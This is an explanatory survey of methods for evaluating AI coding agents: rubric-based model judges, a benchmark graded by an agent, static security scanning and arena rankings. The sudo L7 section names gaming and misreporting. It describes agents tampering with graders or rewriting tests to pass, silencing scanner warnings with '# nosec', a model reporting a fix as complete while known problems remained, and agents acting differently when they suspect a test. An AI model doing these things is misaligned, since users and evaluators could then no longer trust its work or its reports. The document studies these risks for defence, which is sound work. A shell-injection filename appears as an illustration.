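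The judge is fairly consistent because its questions are narrow. Its five verdicts differed on only 4.8% of the criteria. A patch's score can also change when the agent writes a new rubric, because the criteria change. The median rubric has ten criteria, a small sample of everything that someone could reasonably require. If a patch met 80% of all possible requirements, and each rubric were a random sample of ten with equal weights, the patch's score would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) = 0.126 across rubrics. The actual standard deviation is lower, presumably because the agent finds the most important requirements each time.

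New rubrics also change the order of patches within a task. Gerek and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On the 400 patches, tau was 0.960 between repeated judgements and about 0.74 between rubrics. These patches were easy to rank because the sample for each task consisted of the lowest-, middle- and highest-scoring submissions plus the reference patch. On all 1,451 submissions for the same tasks, tau between rubrics was about 0.67.

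For this reason, a team should score all the patches for a task with the same rubric. Averaging three rubrics would reduce the standard deviation from 0.081 to about 0.047, at Gerek and colleagues' median cost of $0.25 per rubric. Much of this noise cancels out over hundreds of tasks, but one rubric's score for one patch can easily be off by a tenth.

Letting the judge reason for longer didn't make it more consistent. At medium effort, it produced about ten times as much output, and its verdicts differed on 6.9% of criteria instead of 4.8%. Nobody checked which setting was more accurate.

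### Lenient and strict cases

Resolved patches scored 0.836 on average and unresolved ones 0.513. Gerek and colleagues call a case lenient if an unresolved patch scores at least 0.836, and strict if a resolved patch scores 0.513 or less. Lenient cases made up 17.9% of the unresolved patches, and strict cases 7.8% of the resolved ones.

These percentages show that the score would work poorly as a pass mark, though they aren't error rates, since a patch can meet most of the requirements and still fail a test. A threshold of 0.836 would accept the 17.9% and reject a large minority of the resolved patches. Lowering it to 0.513 would reject only about 8% of the resolved patches but accept nearly half of the unresolved ones.

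Three tasks illustrate how differently such cases can arise.

In astropy-8707, the request was to let two functions accept raw bytes as well as text. A patch by the system Gru added this but also left a stray fragment, `**kwargs):`, in another file. Python can't load a file containing that line, so the tests could not start. The patch scored 0.943. The judge could have seen the fragment in the diff, but none of the runtime or integrity criteria covered whether the files were valid Python.

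Adding such a criterion would have lowered the score only slightly. With whole-number weights, a score of 0.943 requires a rubric worth at least 35 points, so failing one more must-have criterion would have lowered it to 0.87 at worst. It makes more sense to run a syntax checker first and give zero to any patch that fails it, like a gate in ExpertCrowd-SWE. A syntax checker needs no build and works on any repository in the same language.

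Django-16667 produced 13 lenient cases because of a faulty test, which requires "0-0-0" even though that value was never specified. Nine of the 13 patches edited only the relevant file and scored 1.0, and the other four scored 0.909. Treating every lenient case as a rubric error would wrongly count these 13 against the rubric.

In django-10914, the judge made the mistake. Twelve patches changed the default permission exactly as the reference patch does, and four of those changed nothing else. Three of the four scored 0.76, and the fourth scored 0.24. The whole difference came from four criteria about the effect of the changed line, together worth 11 of the 21 points. Across the 12 patches, the judge marked all four criteria as met for five and as unmet for the other seven.

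In this task, all four verdicts depended on the same reading of one line, so a single mistake dominated the score, which splitting a judgement into small criteria is supposed to prevent. The study of repeated judgements might not reveal such an error either, since a judge can misread a patch the same way five times.

### What human revision fixes

One remedy is to have people correct the rubrics before the judge uses them. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, tried this at Google on bugs found by tools that detect memory errors and similar faults in running programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each of 50 bugs, then one developer edited it and another confirmed the changes.

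They revised 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting text. In 31 rubrics they removed or relaxed unnecessary demands, such as a rule that changes must be minimal, and in ten they loosened criteria that fit only the original fix. Gemini had seen that fix while writing, unlike the agent in Faros AI's study, so its drafts may have needed more of this loosening.

Gemini then judged 115 patches, all of which had already made the failing test pass. Three people labelled the same patches and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The published rates imply the following counts:

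| | Draft rubrics | Revised rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Valid patches that the judge accepted | 29 of 44 | 41 of 44 |
| Invalid patches that the judge accepted | 19 of 71 | 22 of 71 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.57 |

Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Revision nearly eliminated false rejections but didn't reduce false passes. That makes sense if most of the edits were deletions, because removing requirements can't help catch bad patches.

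The comparison also somewhat favours the revised rubrics, because the people who labelled the patches used those rubrics too. If a revised rubric left out a requirement, the labellers would probably miss it as well, and the judge would get credit for overlooking it.

Of the 22 false passes, 14 were on difficult patches that the human raters had initially disagreed about. Human raters agreed much more when they shared a rubric. In a preliminary study of 52 patches, three raters who each wrote their own requirements reached a multi-rater kappa of 0.31, while three new raters with shared rubrics reached 0.66. METR's maintainers also worked without a shared list of requirements, which may be one reason they accepted only 68% of patches that their projects had merged.

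### Biases of model judges

Better criteria can't correct a judge that misreads code. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that model judges give too much credit for idiomatic names, clean structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to defects that can only be found by working out what the code will do at runtime. A judge that reads a diff has to work that out for every criterion about runtime behavior.

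Irrelevant text can also sway a judge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had models choose the better of two pieces of code and added misleading notes to the prompt without changing the code. A distracting note, such as one saying that a candidate had rich formatting and trivia, had the largest effect on a GPT-based judge. It lowered the judge's accuracy at choosing between unit tests from 77.46% to 62.51%.

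A rubric judge answers specific questions about one patch at a time, so it may be harder to distract. Its prompt also contains no such notes, but the agent can still praise its own work in comments inside the patch. The evidence on whether such praise affects judges is mixed. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* ran a randomised experiment in which showing judges the agent's closing message did not make them accept more failed patches.

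Giving the judge tools doesn't remove the problem either. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that Claude reviewers that could run code still accepted at least 45% of patches that pass SWE-bench's tests but are wrong by stricter standards, some of them debatable.

### Stronger agents are harder to judge

Gerek and colleagues' data suggest that the judge may make different mistakes with different agents, which is the main concern when using it to compare them. For the weakest of their 15 systems, resolved patches scored 0.480 higher on average than unresolved ones. For the strongest, which uses Claude Opus 4.5, the gap was only 0.062, so the scores barely separated its successes from its failures.

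Gerek and colleagues present the same pattern as a strength. Ranking the systems only by the scores of their failed patches gave nearly the same order as ranking them by resolve rate, with a rank correlation of 0.968. In their view, the score shows that better systems' failed patches are closer to correct. The test records partly support this, since 29.8% of the strongest system's failed patches passed at least some of the fail-to-pass tests, compared with 3.8% for the weakest.

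But better systems may also write more convincing code, and the judge may give them credit for that. The rank correlation was just as high among patches that passed none of the fail-to-pass tests, where the tests offer no evidence of partial success. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found a similar pattern with judges that had no rubric. On the same tasks, these judges accepted failed patches from the more capable half of 35 agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the other half. The tests may have wrongly rejected some of those patches, so the judges' real bias could be smaller.

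Whatever the cause, it can distort a comparison between two versions of an agent. For one update of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the resolve rate fell by 0.4 points, while two of the three judges showed gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

Correcting the new version's score using the judge's error rates on the old version increased the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction uses the formula given earlier for METR's maintainers, which divides by the difference between the shares of good and bad patches that the judge accepts. For the judge GPT-5 mini, the median shares were about 0.87 and 0.66, so the formula divides by 0.21. If the new version's patches look better without being better, and the judge accepts four points more of them, the corrected resolve rate rises by 19 points.

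The systems in Faros AI's ranking are easy to tell apart because their resolve rates range from 25% to 79%. Two current agents a few points apart are much harder to rank, and a team comparing them would have to establish the true result for a sample of tasks. The judge may then add little. In the *Frozen Judges* data, combining model verdicts with test results for 80 tasks made the estimated difference between two versions only 5% more precise than using the test results alone.

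## sudo L7: a grading agent that reads the work and runs the code

Gerek and colleagues found that a model judge that only reads a diff can miss a defect that stops the program from starting. A grading agent can start the program, and it can also read the coding agent's steps and its final message to the user. Surge AI, a company that produces training data and evaluations for AI developers, uses this kind of grader in sudo L7, a benchmark it released in October 2026. L7 is the job level of a staff engineer, a senior programmer whose work includes spotting problems that nobody has mentioned.

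### Requests that a fixed test suite can't grade

Suppose a user asks an agent to "make this faster". One agent rewrites a slow database query. Another stores results to avoid recomputing them. A third finds that the delay comes from an outside service and recommends changing nothing, which leaves no code to test. A test written in advance would have to time a specific operation on chosen data against a set limit, and the user specified none of these. It might also pass a program that is fast only because it shows outdated results.

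Sudo L7 has 60 open requests like this one, each with a snapshot of a repository. Of these, 38 use private code from three companies and 22 use open-source projects. Engineers at staff level or above wrote each task from a point where a leading model had failed, so the scores, like ExpertCrowd-SWE's, measure performance on difficult cases. The right response may be a patch, a code review, a rollout plan or an explanation of why the obvious change would do harm. Ten of the requests rest on a false premise that the agent should correct.

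Each task has a rubric that the agent never sees. The 60 rubrics contain 1,287 criteria, with a median of 22 per task, and most criteria have one of four severities:

| Severity | Criteria | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Crux | 69 | The point of the task |
| Critical | 305 | Missing it sinks the work |
| Major | 632 | Missing it may sink the work |
| Minor | 191 | Desirable but rarely decisive |

The remaining 90 criteria give extra credit and have no severity. An attempt passes only if it fully meets every crux and critical criterion (there are about six of these per task). Missing any of the others doesn't fail an attempt, so an agent could in principle miss all of the roughly ten major criteria in a typical task and still pass.

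Heiner and colleagues, who describe the benchmark, keep its real criteria private but wrote an example. A company's system receives automatic messages from its partners, and the user wants it to confirm even those it fails to process, so that the partners stop resending them. The failed messages could then be lost for good. An agent meets this critical criterion if it keeps a copy of each failed message or warns the user about the loss. A test could look for the copy only if its author knew where the agent would store it, and it couldn't check for the warning at all.

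Of the 374 crux and critical criteria, 203 are not about whether the requested code works. Many of these cover whether the agent checked its work, questioned a bad assumption or honestly reported what it had done. In 55 of the 60 tasks, an attempt with working code can still fail because it misses one of these criteria.

### One grading run

1. The agent works in a container for up to five hours without web access. Nobody answers its questions, so it can ask them only in its final report, which ends the attempt.
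2. A program saves the transcript, which is the log of the agent's messages and commands, along with every change the agent made to the repository.
3. In 44 tasks, the program also runs automatic checks, usually the project's own tests, and marks any failures that existed before the agent started.
4. The grader receives the criteria, the results of these checks and notes from the task's author about the repository. It is OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, running in the company's coding tool Codex.
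5. The grader reads the transcript, inspects the changes and runs the code. In 17 tasks it can also open the application in a browser.
6. It marks each criterion as pass, partial or fail and cites its evidence. Only then does the benchmark apply the severities and the pass rule.

The grader uses test results as evidence, but they never decide the score. In the pylint task, the grader could find that the tests failed only because of a helper function's name, and then check the diagram itself. The author's notes give the grader facts that are hard to discover from the code, but also any mistakes they contain.

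The grader has no information about which criteria are crux or critical, so it can't be stricter or more lenient with the ones that decide the outcome. Surge AI can also apply a different pass rule to the stored verdicts without regrading.

Nearly every criterion comes with instructions on how to apply it, and *Trace2Eval* (2026) suggests that these matter. Its grading agent started with the same rubric as the human graders, but the agent's scores didn't match theirs well enough until the researchers adapted the rubric for it.

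The grader works in the container the agent has just used, so an agent could try to leave something behind that affects its grade. The benchmark adds the rubric only after the agent has finished, stops any programs still running, and has the grader ignore instruction files left in the repository. It takes the grade directly from the grader's output and records signs of tampering. If an agent rewrites the tests so that they always pass, the grader sees the rewritten tests among the changes. DeepSWE uses a simpler defence, a fresh container, but it only has to run tests on the final code. Heiner and colleagues don't report how often signs of tampering appeared, or whether anyone tried to defeat the safeguards.

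### An unmentioned hazard and an unnecessary feature

One of the tasks looks trivial, since the request is only to correct a misspelled variable in a Terraform file. Terraform sets up servers and networks from configuration files, and some edits make it delete a component and build a new one. Deploying this fix could replace the load balancer, which distributes incoming traffic among servers, so the rubric rewards an agent that warns the user before anyone deploys it. A grader that looked only at the patch would have to give two identical patches the same score, even if only one of the agents had warned the user.

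The opposite mistake is to do too much. The user of a charitable giving app asked for a way to split a donation between several organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and new database structures, and all 267 of its tests and four browser tests passed. But the app could already split donations, so the project would now have two systems for one feature. The agent had come across the relevant code while working. The rubric checks whether it pointed out the existing feature and asked what the user needed.

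A benchmark with only hidden hazards would favour agents that warn about everything. Cases like the donation task are meant to balance this. Heiner and colleagues don't publish separate results for the two kinds of task, so outsiders can't tell whether a model did well by judging each request or by always being cautious.

The final report can also determine the outcome. In a task about unreliable fraud labels in a dataset, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it failed because it opened its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" although known problems remained. Claude Sonnet 5.5 described the one bug it had fixed, the checks it had added to expose the other problems, and what it couldn't repair without the actual data. A user who believed Claude Opus 5.5's report might have trained a model on faulty labels.

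An agent that suspects it is being tested may describe its work more carefully than usual, so its reports and conduct may be less representative of ordinary use than its code. Snorkel AI (2026), another company that builds evaluations, searched agents' records for signs that they knew they were in a benchmark and found far more of these signs with Claude Fable 5.

### Results in November 2026

Surge AI ran 19 models three times on each task. The table shows the top seven models and the last. The two margins are 95% margins of error in percentage points, calculated with Heiner and colleagues' formulas.

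| Model | Attempts passed | Smaller margin | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 52.2% | ±7.3 | ±12.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.6% | ±7.3 | ±12.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.1% | ±7.3 | ±12.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.9% | ±6.9 | ±12.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.2% | ±6.8 | ±11.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.1% | ±6.8 | ±11.7 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 18.9% | ±5.7 | ±9.9 |
| GLM 5.3 | 9.4% | ±4.3 | ±7.4 |

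There are two margins because three attempts at one task give less information than one attempt at each of three tasks. If a model's attempts at the same task always ended the same way, its 180 attempts would give only 60 separate results, and the larger margin would apply. The smaller margin would apply if all tasks were equally hard for the model and its attempts were independent. The leaderboard doesn't show results for individual tasks, so outsiders can't tell where the true margin falls between the two.

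The margin for a gap between two models is wider, since both scores are uncertain. Claude Fable 5.2 is 6.1 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, which is within even the smaller margin of 10.3 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 comes from only eight attempts out of 180. Claude Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 exceeds the larger margin of 17.3 points. Of the 171 pairs of models, 78 differ by more than the larger margin.

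On the sudo L7 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 scored slightly below GPT-6.1 Sol, and only three of the six gaps between the three leading Claude models and the two GPT models exceed the larger margin. These results support a more limited claim than the one on Surge AI's blog the same day, which summarised a comparison of the top Claude and GPT models as "Every Claude beat every GPT." Surge AI has a commercial interest in the field, but not an obvious one in this result, because it has done work for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

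*Senior SWE-Bench*, a similar benchmark from Snorkel AI, has 100 tasks and also uses an agent to check running software in some of them. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by only 2.5 points on its main score, compared with 15 points on sudo L7. The two benchmarks use different tasks, and Snorkel AI ran both models with the same agent software, while Surge AI used each developer's own. The size of a model's lead may therefore depend heavily on the benchmark.

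### How often graders and engineers agree

To test possible graders, Heiner and colleagues had software engineers judge attempts at 14 tasks from a wider pool. On five of those tasks, a second engineer judged the same attempts without seeing the first engineer's labels. The published comparison covers these five tasks and measures how often each rater agreed with the first engineer on individual criteria and on which of two attempts was better.

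| Rater | Agreement on 293 verdicts (95% interval) | Same preference, out of 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Second engineer | 85% (78–92) | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85% (79–90) | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% (80–91) | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% (78–93) | 9 |

The models did as well as a second engineer on individual criteria. However, 85% agreement is less impressive if most verdicts are the same. If both raters passed 80% of the criteria, they would agree on 68% by chance, and 85% agreement would give a Cohen's kappa of only 0.53.

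The engineers' verdicts also weren't fully independent of the models'. Whenever the three model graders agreed on a criterion, both engineers saw that verdict before they confirmed or overturned it. This could have raised the engineers' agreement with each other and with the models. If the models had been unanimous on 70% of the criteria and both engineers had accepted all of those verdicts, 85% agreement overall would mean agreement on only half of the rest. Heiner and colleagues don't give the actual share of unanimous verdicts. Having engineers label a new sample before seeing any model's verdict would remove the problem.

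The preferences varied more. GPT-6 Astra chose the same attempt as the engineer in 9 of 15 pairs, where random choice would match in seven or eight. With so few pairs, its true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 84%, so this is weak evidence that it is worse than the others. The result does show that a grader can match an engineer on most criteria and still often disagree about which attempt is better.

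The largest omission from the published figures is GPT-6 Sol, the model that grades the leaderboard. Surge AI chose it after an internal comparison, which included the engineers' labels, and judged it about as good as more expensive graders. GPT-6 Sol also comes from the same developer as two of the models it grades. Three Claude models lead the leaderboard, so any bias towards those two didn't put them first, but it could affect close comparisons further down.

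### When one wrong verdict fails an attempt

The pass rule magnifies the effect of grading errors. Suppose a task has six crux and critical criteria, and the grader gets each verdict wrong 8% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters this accurate would agree on about 85% of yes-or-no verdicts, as the engineers did. An attempt that met all six criteria would pass only 61% of the time, while an attempt that missed one would pass about 5% of the time. An agent that should pass 85% of its attempts would then score about 52%, and gaps between models' scores would shrink by nearly half.

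The real effect is probably smaller, because errors tend to cluster on a few debatable criteria and the most important criteria may be the clearest. Still, under a rule this strict, random errors will lower a good model's score much more than they raise it.

At launch, Surge AI graded one attempt per task three times. It now grades three attempts once each, which estimates a model's pass rate better because it averages over differences between attempts as well as between gradings. But the results no longer show how often the grader would grade the same attempt differently. *Trace2Eval* still collects evidence and grades in three independent rounds.

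Snorkel AI (2026) replaced its single judge with a panel of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, partly to reduce a judge's bias towards models from the same company. Averaging their scores made repeated judgements of the same patch more consistent and lowered scores by about 4%.

For sudo L7, a second grader from another developer could review only the attempts that failed on a single crux or critical criterion, and an engineer could settle disagreements between the two graders. Finding false passes would require a similar check on a sample of passing attempts.

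## Static analysis of security and maintainability in agents' patches

Sudo L7's grading agent may judge the same patch differently on another run, and each verdict requires running a strong model. A static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, uses almost no compute and gives the same result each time if its version and settings stay the same. It can't determine whether a patch does what the user asked, so it can only supplement other graders.

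### What a program can learn without running the code

The simplest check is whether the code is valid. A parser, which breaks code into its grammatical parts, finds syntax errors such as the stray fragment that Faros AI's model judge missed. A type checker finds operations on the wrong kind of value, such as adding a number to text.

Some security scanners look for patterns, such as a call to a function known to be dangerous. Others trace data from outside the program through the code and warn if it reaches a sensitive operation without a safety check. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) describes a flaw of this second kind in a patch that the model Llama 3.3 wrote for the project Qiskit. The patch used `eval()` to run user input as Python code, so an attacker could have supplied harmful commands. The developers' own fix strictly sanitizes the input.

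Other tools measure features that may make code harder to maintain. Clone detectors find duplicated blocks. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, roughly one plus the number of decisions, such as `if` statements.

### Grading a patch by the change in warnings

Most large projects already have warnings before an agent touches them, so a grader has to scan the code before and after the patch. Suppose a project starts with 40 warnings, and three agents submit patches for the same task:

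| | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | 30 | 600 | 100 |
| Old warnings removed | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| New warnings | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Warnings afterwards | 42 | 46 | 34 |
| New warnings per 100 added lines | 6.7 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

A different patch comes out best under each way of counting warnings. Patch C leaves the fewest warnings, but only because it deleted an old module that had ten. Patch B has the lowest rate per line because it is so long. When patches do the same job, the number of new warnings is the fairest measure, and patch A adds the fewest. The rate per line is more useful across different tasks, where a patch may be long because there was more to do.

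The grader also has to recognise old warnings that have moved. If a patch adds ten lines at the top of a file, every warning below gets a new line number, and a grader that matches warnings by line number would count them all as new.

A warning can also disappear while the problem remains. Here a program passes a file name to an image converter:

```python
# Original: the scanner warns about this line
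subprocess.run("convert " + name + " out.png", shell=True)

# Warning silenced
subprocess.run("convert " + name + " out.png", shell=True)  # nosec

# Cause removed
subprocess.run(["convert", name, "out.png"])
```

If a user names a file `a.png; rm -r uploads;`, the original code and the silenced version both delete the uploads, because the shell runs the text after the semicolon as another command. The comment `# nosec` makes Bandit, a Python scanner, skip the line. A grader can run the scanner with such comments ignored. It's harder to catch an agent that rewrites the dangerous call in a form the scanner doesn't recognise.

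Security tests that search the code instead of running it have the same weakness. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that patches could sometimes pass the tests in an earlier collection by adding specific comments. They rewrote the tests to attack the running program. As a control, they pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments and required each security test to reject the result.

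### Three scanners on SWE-bench patches

Sajadi and colleagues scanned patches for all 21,294 issues in SWE-bench's training and test sets. The four agents they studied had patches only for the 2,294 test issues. The procedure had three steps:

1. Run the scanners CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit on the changed files before and after the patch, and keep only new findings.
2. Discard a finding unless at least two of the scanners report something new in the same file.
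3. Have one researcher read what is left and remove false alarms.

| Patches | Issues | Findings after the vote | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 185 | 135 |
| Developers | 21,294 | 17 | 12 |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 195 | 44 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 54 | 4 |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |
| Developers | 2,294 | 3 | 2 |

Before the vote, Llama's patches had 1,440 new findings and the developers' had 1,398, so a count of new warnings would have shown almost none of the elevenfold difference. These totals are rough, because the counts for the individual scanners add up to 1,768 and 1,105. The comparison is also a little unfair to Llama, because it had to write out complete files, while a developer could change a few lines.

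The scanners disagreed widely. In the developers' patches, Bandit reported 1,055 new problems, CodeQL 41 and Semgrep 9. Requiring two scanners to agree removes many false alarms but also discards any real flaw that only one scanner detects. The manual check covered only findings that met this requirement, so nobody knows how many real flaws were discarded.

A grader must also decide which files belong to the patch. Of the 195 findings for OpenHands, 75 were in packages and tool files that the agent had left in the repository, and 35 were in scripts for reproducing the bug. Three issues accounted for 35 of the 44 confirmed flaws, so the total is a poor measure of how the agent usually behaves.

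### Tests that attack the running program

For each agent, the confirmed flaws affected at most 11 of the 2,294 test issues. Benchmarks with security tests report much higher rates, partly because they choose tasks in which security matters.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built SusVibes from 186 features that developers had once written insecurely and later fixed. The agent gets a request for one of these features, with no mention of the security risk. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet passed the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks, but passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%.

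In one task, the agent had to write Django's function for checking a password. Its version returned immediately if an account had no usable password, whereas the secure version does some dummy work first so that every login attempt takes about the same time. An attacker could use the difference in timing to find out which usernames exist. A scanner that looks for dangerous calls would miss this flaw, since returning early is normal.

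Wu and colleagues tested six newer models on 450 tasks in seven languages, derived from 150 real vulnerabilities. The models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and security tests on only 25.1%. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of passing both from 24.7% to 46.2%.

Across the six models, 34.3% of attempts at tasks involving memory safety passed both kinds of test, compared with 0.7% for tasks involving information exposure. Memory errors often need only a local check, such as whether an index is within bounds. Whether a response reveals too much depends on who is allowed to see the data, and if the code doesn't specify that, a scanner can't check it either.

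A patch can pass a security test and still have flaws that the test doesn't cover. These benchmarks also don't show that agents write less secure code than people, because every task comes from a mistake that made it into real software.

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses both exploit programs and static analysis, and reports the results separately. The benchmark, first released as SecureAgentBench, has 105 tasks in C and C++. A working patch counts as vulnerable if a program written to trigger the original flaw still does so, and as suspicious if it doesn't but Semgrep reports a new risk. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with working patches for 46.7% of the tasks and working patches that were neither vulnerable nor suspicious for 23.8%.

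Chen and colleagues then read 120 of the programs that Semgrep had flagged. They judged 11.4% vulnerable, 39.0% risky under certain conditions and 49.6% harmless. They found 4.9% of agents' patches suspicious when compared with the code before the change, but only 2.6% when compared with the human patch. Nearly half of the suspicious patches therefore had no warnings beyond those in the human version.

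### The September 2026 study of 37,623 pull requests

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examines 33,596 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) submitted to real projects, and 4,027 from people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025. It searches the added lines for text patterns called security smells, such as a password written into the code. A match may or may not be a real flaw.

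At least one smell appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. The odds of a smell, meaning the probability of having at least one divided by the probability of having none, were about 0.030 for the agents and 0.048 for the humans. The odds ratio of agents to humans, calculated before rounding, was 0.63 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.85), so the agents' odds were 37% lower.

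This result covers only the 8,933 pull requests with suitable Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code. People wrote 1,225 of them, and about 56 of those had a smell. Codex wrote 59% of the agents' pull requests, so the pooled figure mostly reflects Codex. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, about twice the human rate, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so there was more code that could contain a smell.

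A faulty search pattern can badly distort such counts. An early pattern for unsafe file paths also matched ordinary import statements, which inflated that category's count about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected the pattern.

No agent did best on every measure of maintainability. Codex added fewer to-do notes and overlong lines than people did, while Claude Code wrote more deeply nested code than the others. Claude Code also had the fewest later commits per 100 changed lines, with a median of 0.5 compared with 5.3 for people. But its pull requests were almost ten times as long, so dividing by length could produce nearly all of that gap. The difference in the total number of later commits was negligible.

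Projects reverted (undid) 6.1% of Codex's pull requests within 90 days of merging, compared with 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's. The other three agents' rates were not clearly different from the human rate. To find reverts, the study searched the messages of later commits to the file that the pull request had changed most. As described, this search could also count a commit that undid someone else's change to the same file, and it misses faulty code that a developer rewrote without mentioning a revert.

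None of these results shows that an agent would write safer code than a person given the same task. People choose which work to give an agent, and if they hand over small fixes and write the login code themselves, human pull requests will contain more password smells even if an agent would have written that code no more safely. The human sample also comes only from projects that have agents' pull requests, while most of the agents' pull requests come from projects with no human pull requests in the sample. Researchers would have to assign similar tasks to agents and people at random to separate the effect of the author from the effect of the task.

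### How measurement choices change a survival study

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how much conclusions about merged code depend on the method. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests until someone changed or deleted them, or until the end of 2025. They compared agents with people using a hazard ratio. A ratio of 1.5 means an agent's unchanged line is 50% more likely than a human one to be changed at any given moment, while a ratio below 1 means agents' lines last longer.

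They varied nine choices, including how to track a line. A tracker that goes by line number can report a change when someone has just inserted text higher up. In a manual check, 36% of the changes it reported were real, compared with 99% for a tracker that followed the line itself. On the same sample of lines, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.99 with the line-number tracker and 1.29 with the more accurate one.

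How uncertainty was calculated mattered even more. Twenty-two analyses compared Devin's code with human code across all repositories. When they treated every line as independent, 15 found that Devin's lines changed significantly sooner. But a single commit can change hundreds of lines in one project, so those lines aren't independent evidence. After accounting for this, only three analyses still found that Devin's lines changed significantly sooner, no more than chance would produce, and one found that they lasted longer. When Devin's code was compared only with human code in the same repositories, none of the 22 analyses found a difference. But only 31 repositories had both, so these analyses could have detected only differences of about threefold or more.

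The evidence for the other four agents, mostly Copilot, was stronger. Their lines lasted longer than human lines in 13 of 22 analyses across repositories and 11 of 22 within them, both more than chance would produce.

Code that survives only briefly isn't necessarily poor, because developers also change good code to extend it. After correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the changes fixed a defect, in both agents' and human code. The team's earlier study classified changes by keyword, and "auth" also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to commits. This made agents' code seem to need far more preventive work than human code.

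### Maintainability over repeated changes

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) tests 15 models on the same 36 programming problems, divided into 196 steps. At each step, the agent gets a new requirement and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent writes a search tool for Python files and later has to add support for five more languages. If it built Python's rules into every function, it then has to rewrite much of its code.

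Two static measures track the code:

mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

verbosity = lines that are duplicated or match a rule for wasteful code / all lines

For example, a program might have five functions with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each, and one with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines. The small functions have a combined mass of 80 and the large one 200, so erosion is 200/280, or 0.71. If an agent split the large function into pieces with a complexity of 10 or less, erosion would fall to zero even if the splits made no sense.

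Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 human-run Python projects, and verbosity averaged 0.44 and 0.19 respectively. The verbosity comparison favours people, because Orlanski and colleagues based many of the rules for wasteful code on agents' habits. The erosion comparison doesn't have that bias, but it is still between small programs written from scratch and established projects.

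It's also unclear whether low erosion makes code easier to extend. An instruction to avoid wasteful code reduced GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps at which its program passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The instruction may have hurt the model's work in other ways, hiding a benefit of lower erosion. A cleaner test would be to give a new agent the versions of a program written with and without the instruction, use the same prompt for both, and compare how well it adds the next feature.

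## Arenas: ranking coding assistants by pairwise human votes

In an arena, a user asks for code, two AI systems with hidden names respond, and the user picks the better answer. A statistical model then turns many users' votes into a ranking. Users judge the answers by their own standards, whereas tests, rubrics and static analysers apply standards that someone set in advance.

An arena doesn't require tests or reference solutions, so it can use people's real work, including requests too vague to test. The votes are also direct evidence of which assistant people prefer. But a win means only that a user preferred one answer to another, and both may be wrong.

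### From votes to ratings

Most arenas use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each system *i* a strength *βᵢ* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*βᵢ*) / (exp(*βᵢ*) + exp(*βⱼ*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*βⱼ* − *βᵢ*))

Only the difference between the two strengths matters. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Operators then usually convert them to the Elo scale, which chess players use. On that scale, a system with a lead of *D* points wins with probability

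P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

In Cognition's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.6 has 1,098 points and Kimi K2.6 has 1,028. With *D* = 70, the power of ten is 0.668, so users should prefer Claude Opus 4.6 about 1/1.668, or 60%, of the time. But the margins of error are ±14 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and ±65 for Kimi K2.6. If the two errors are independent, the true lead could be anywhere from 3 to 137 points, and the chance of winning from just over 50% to 69%.

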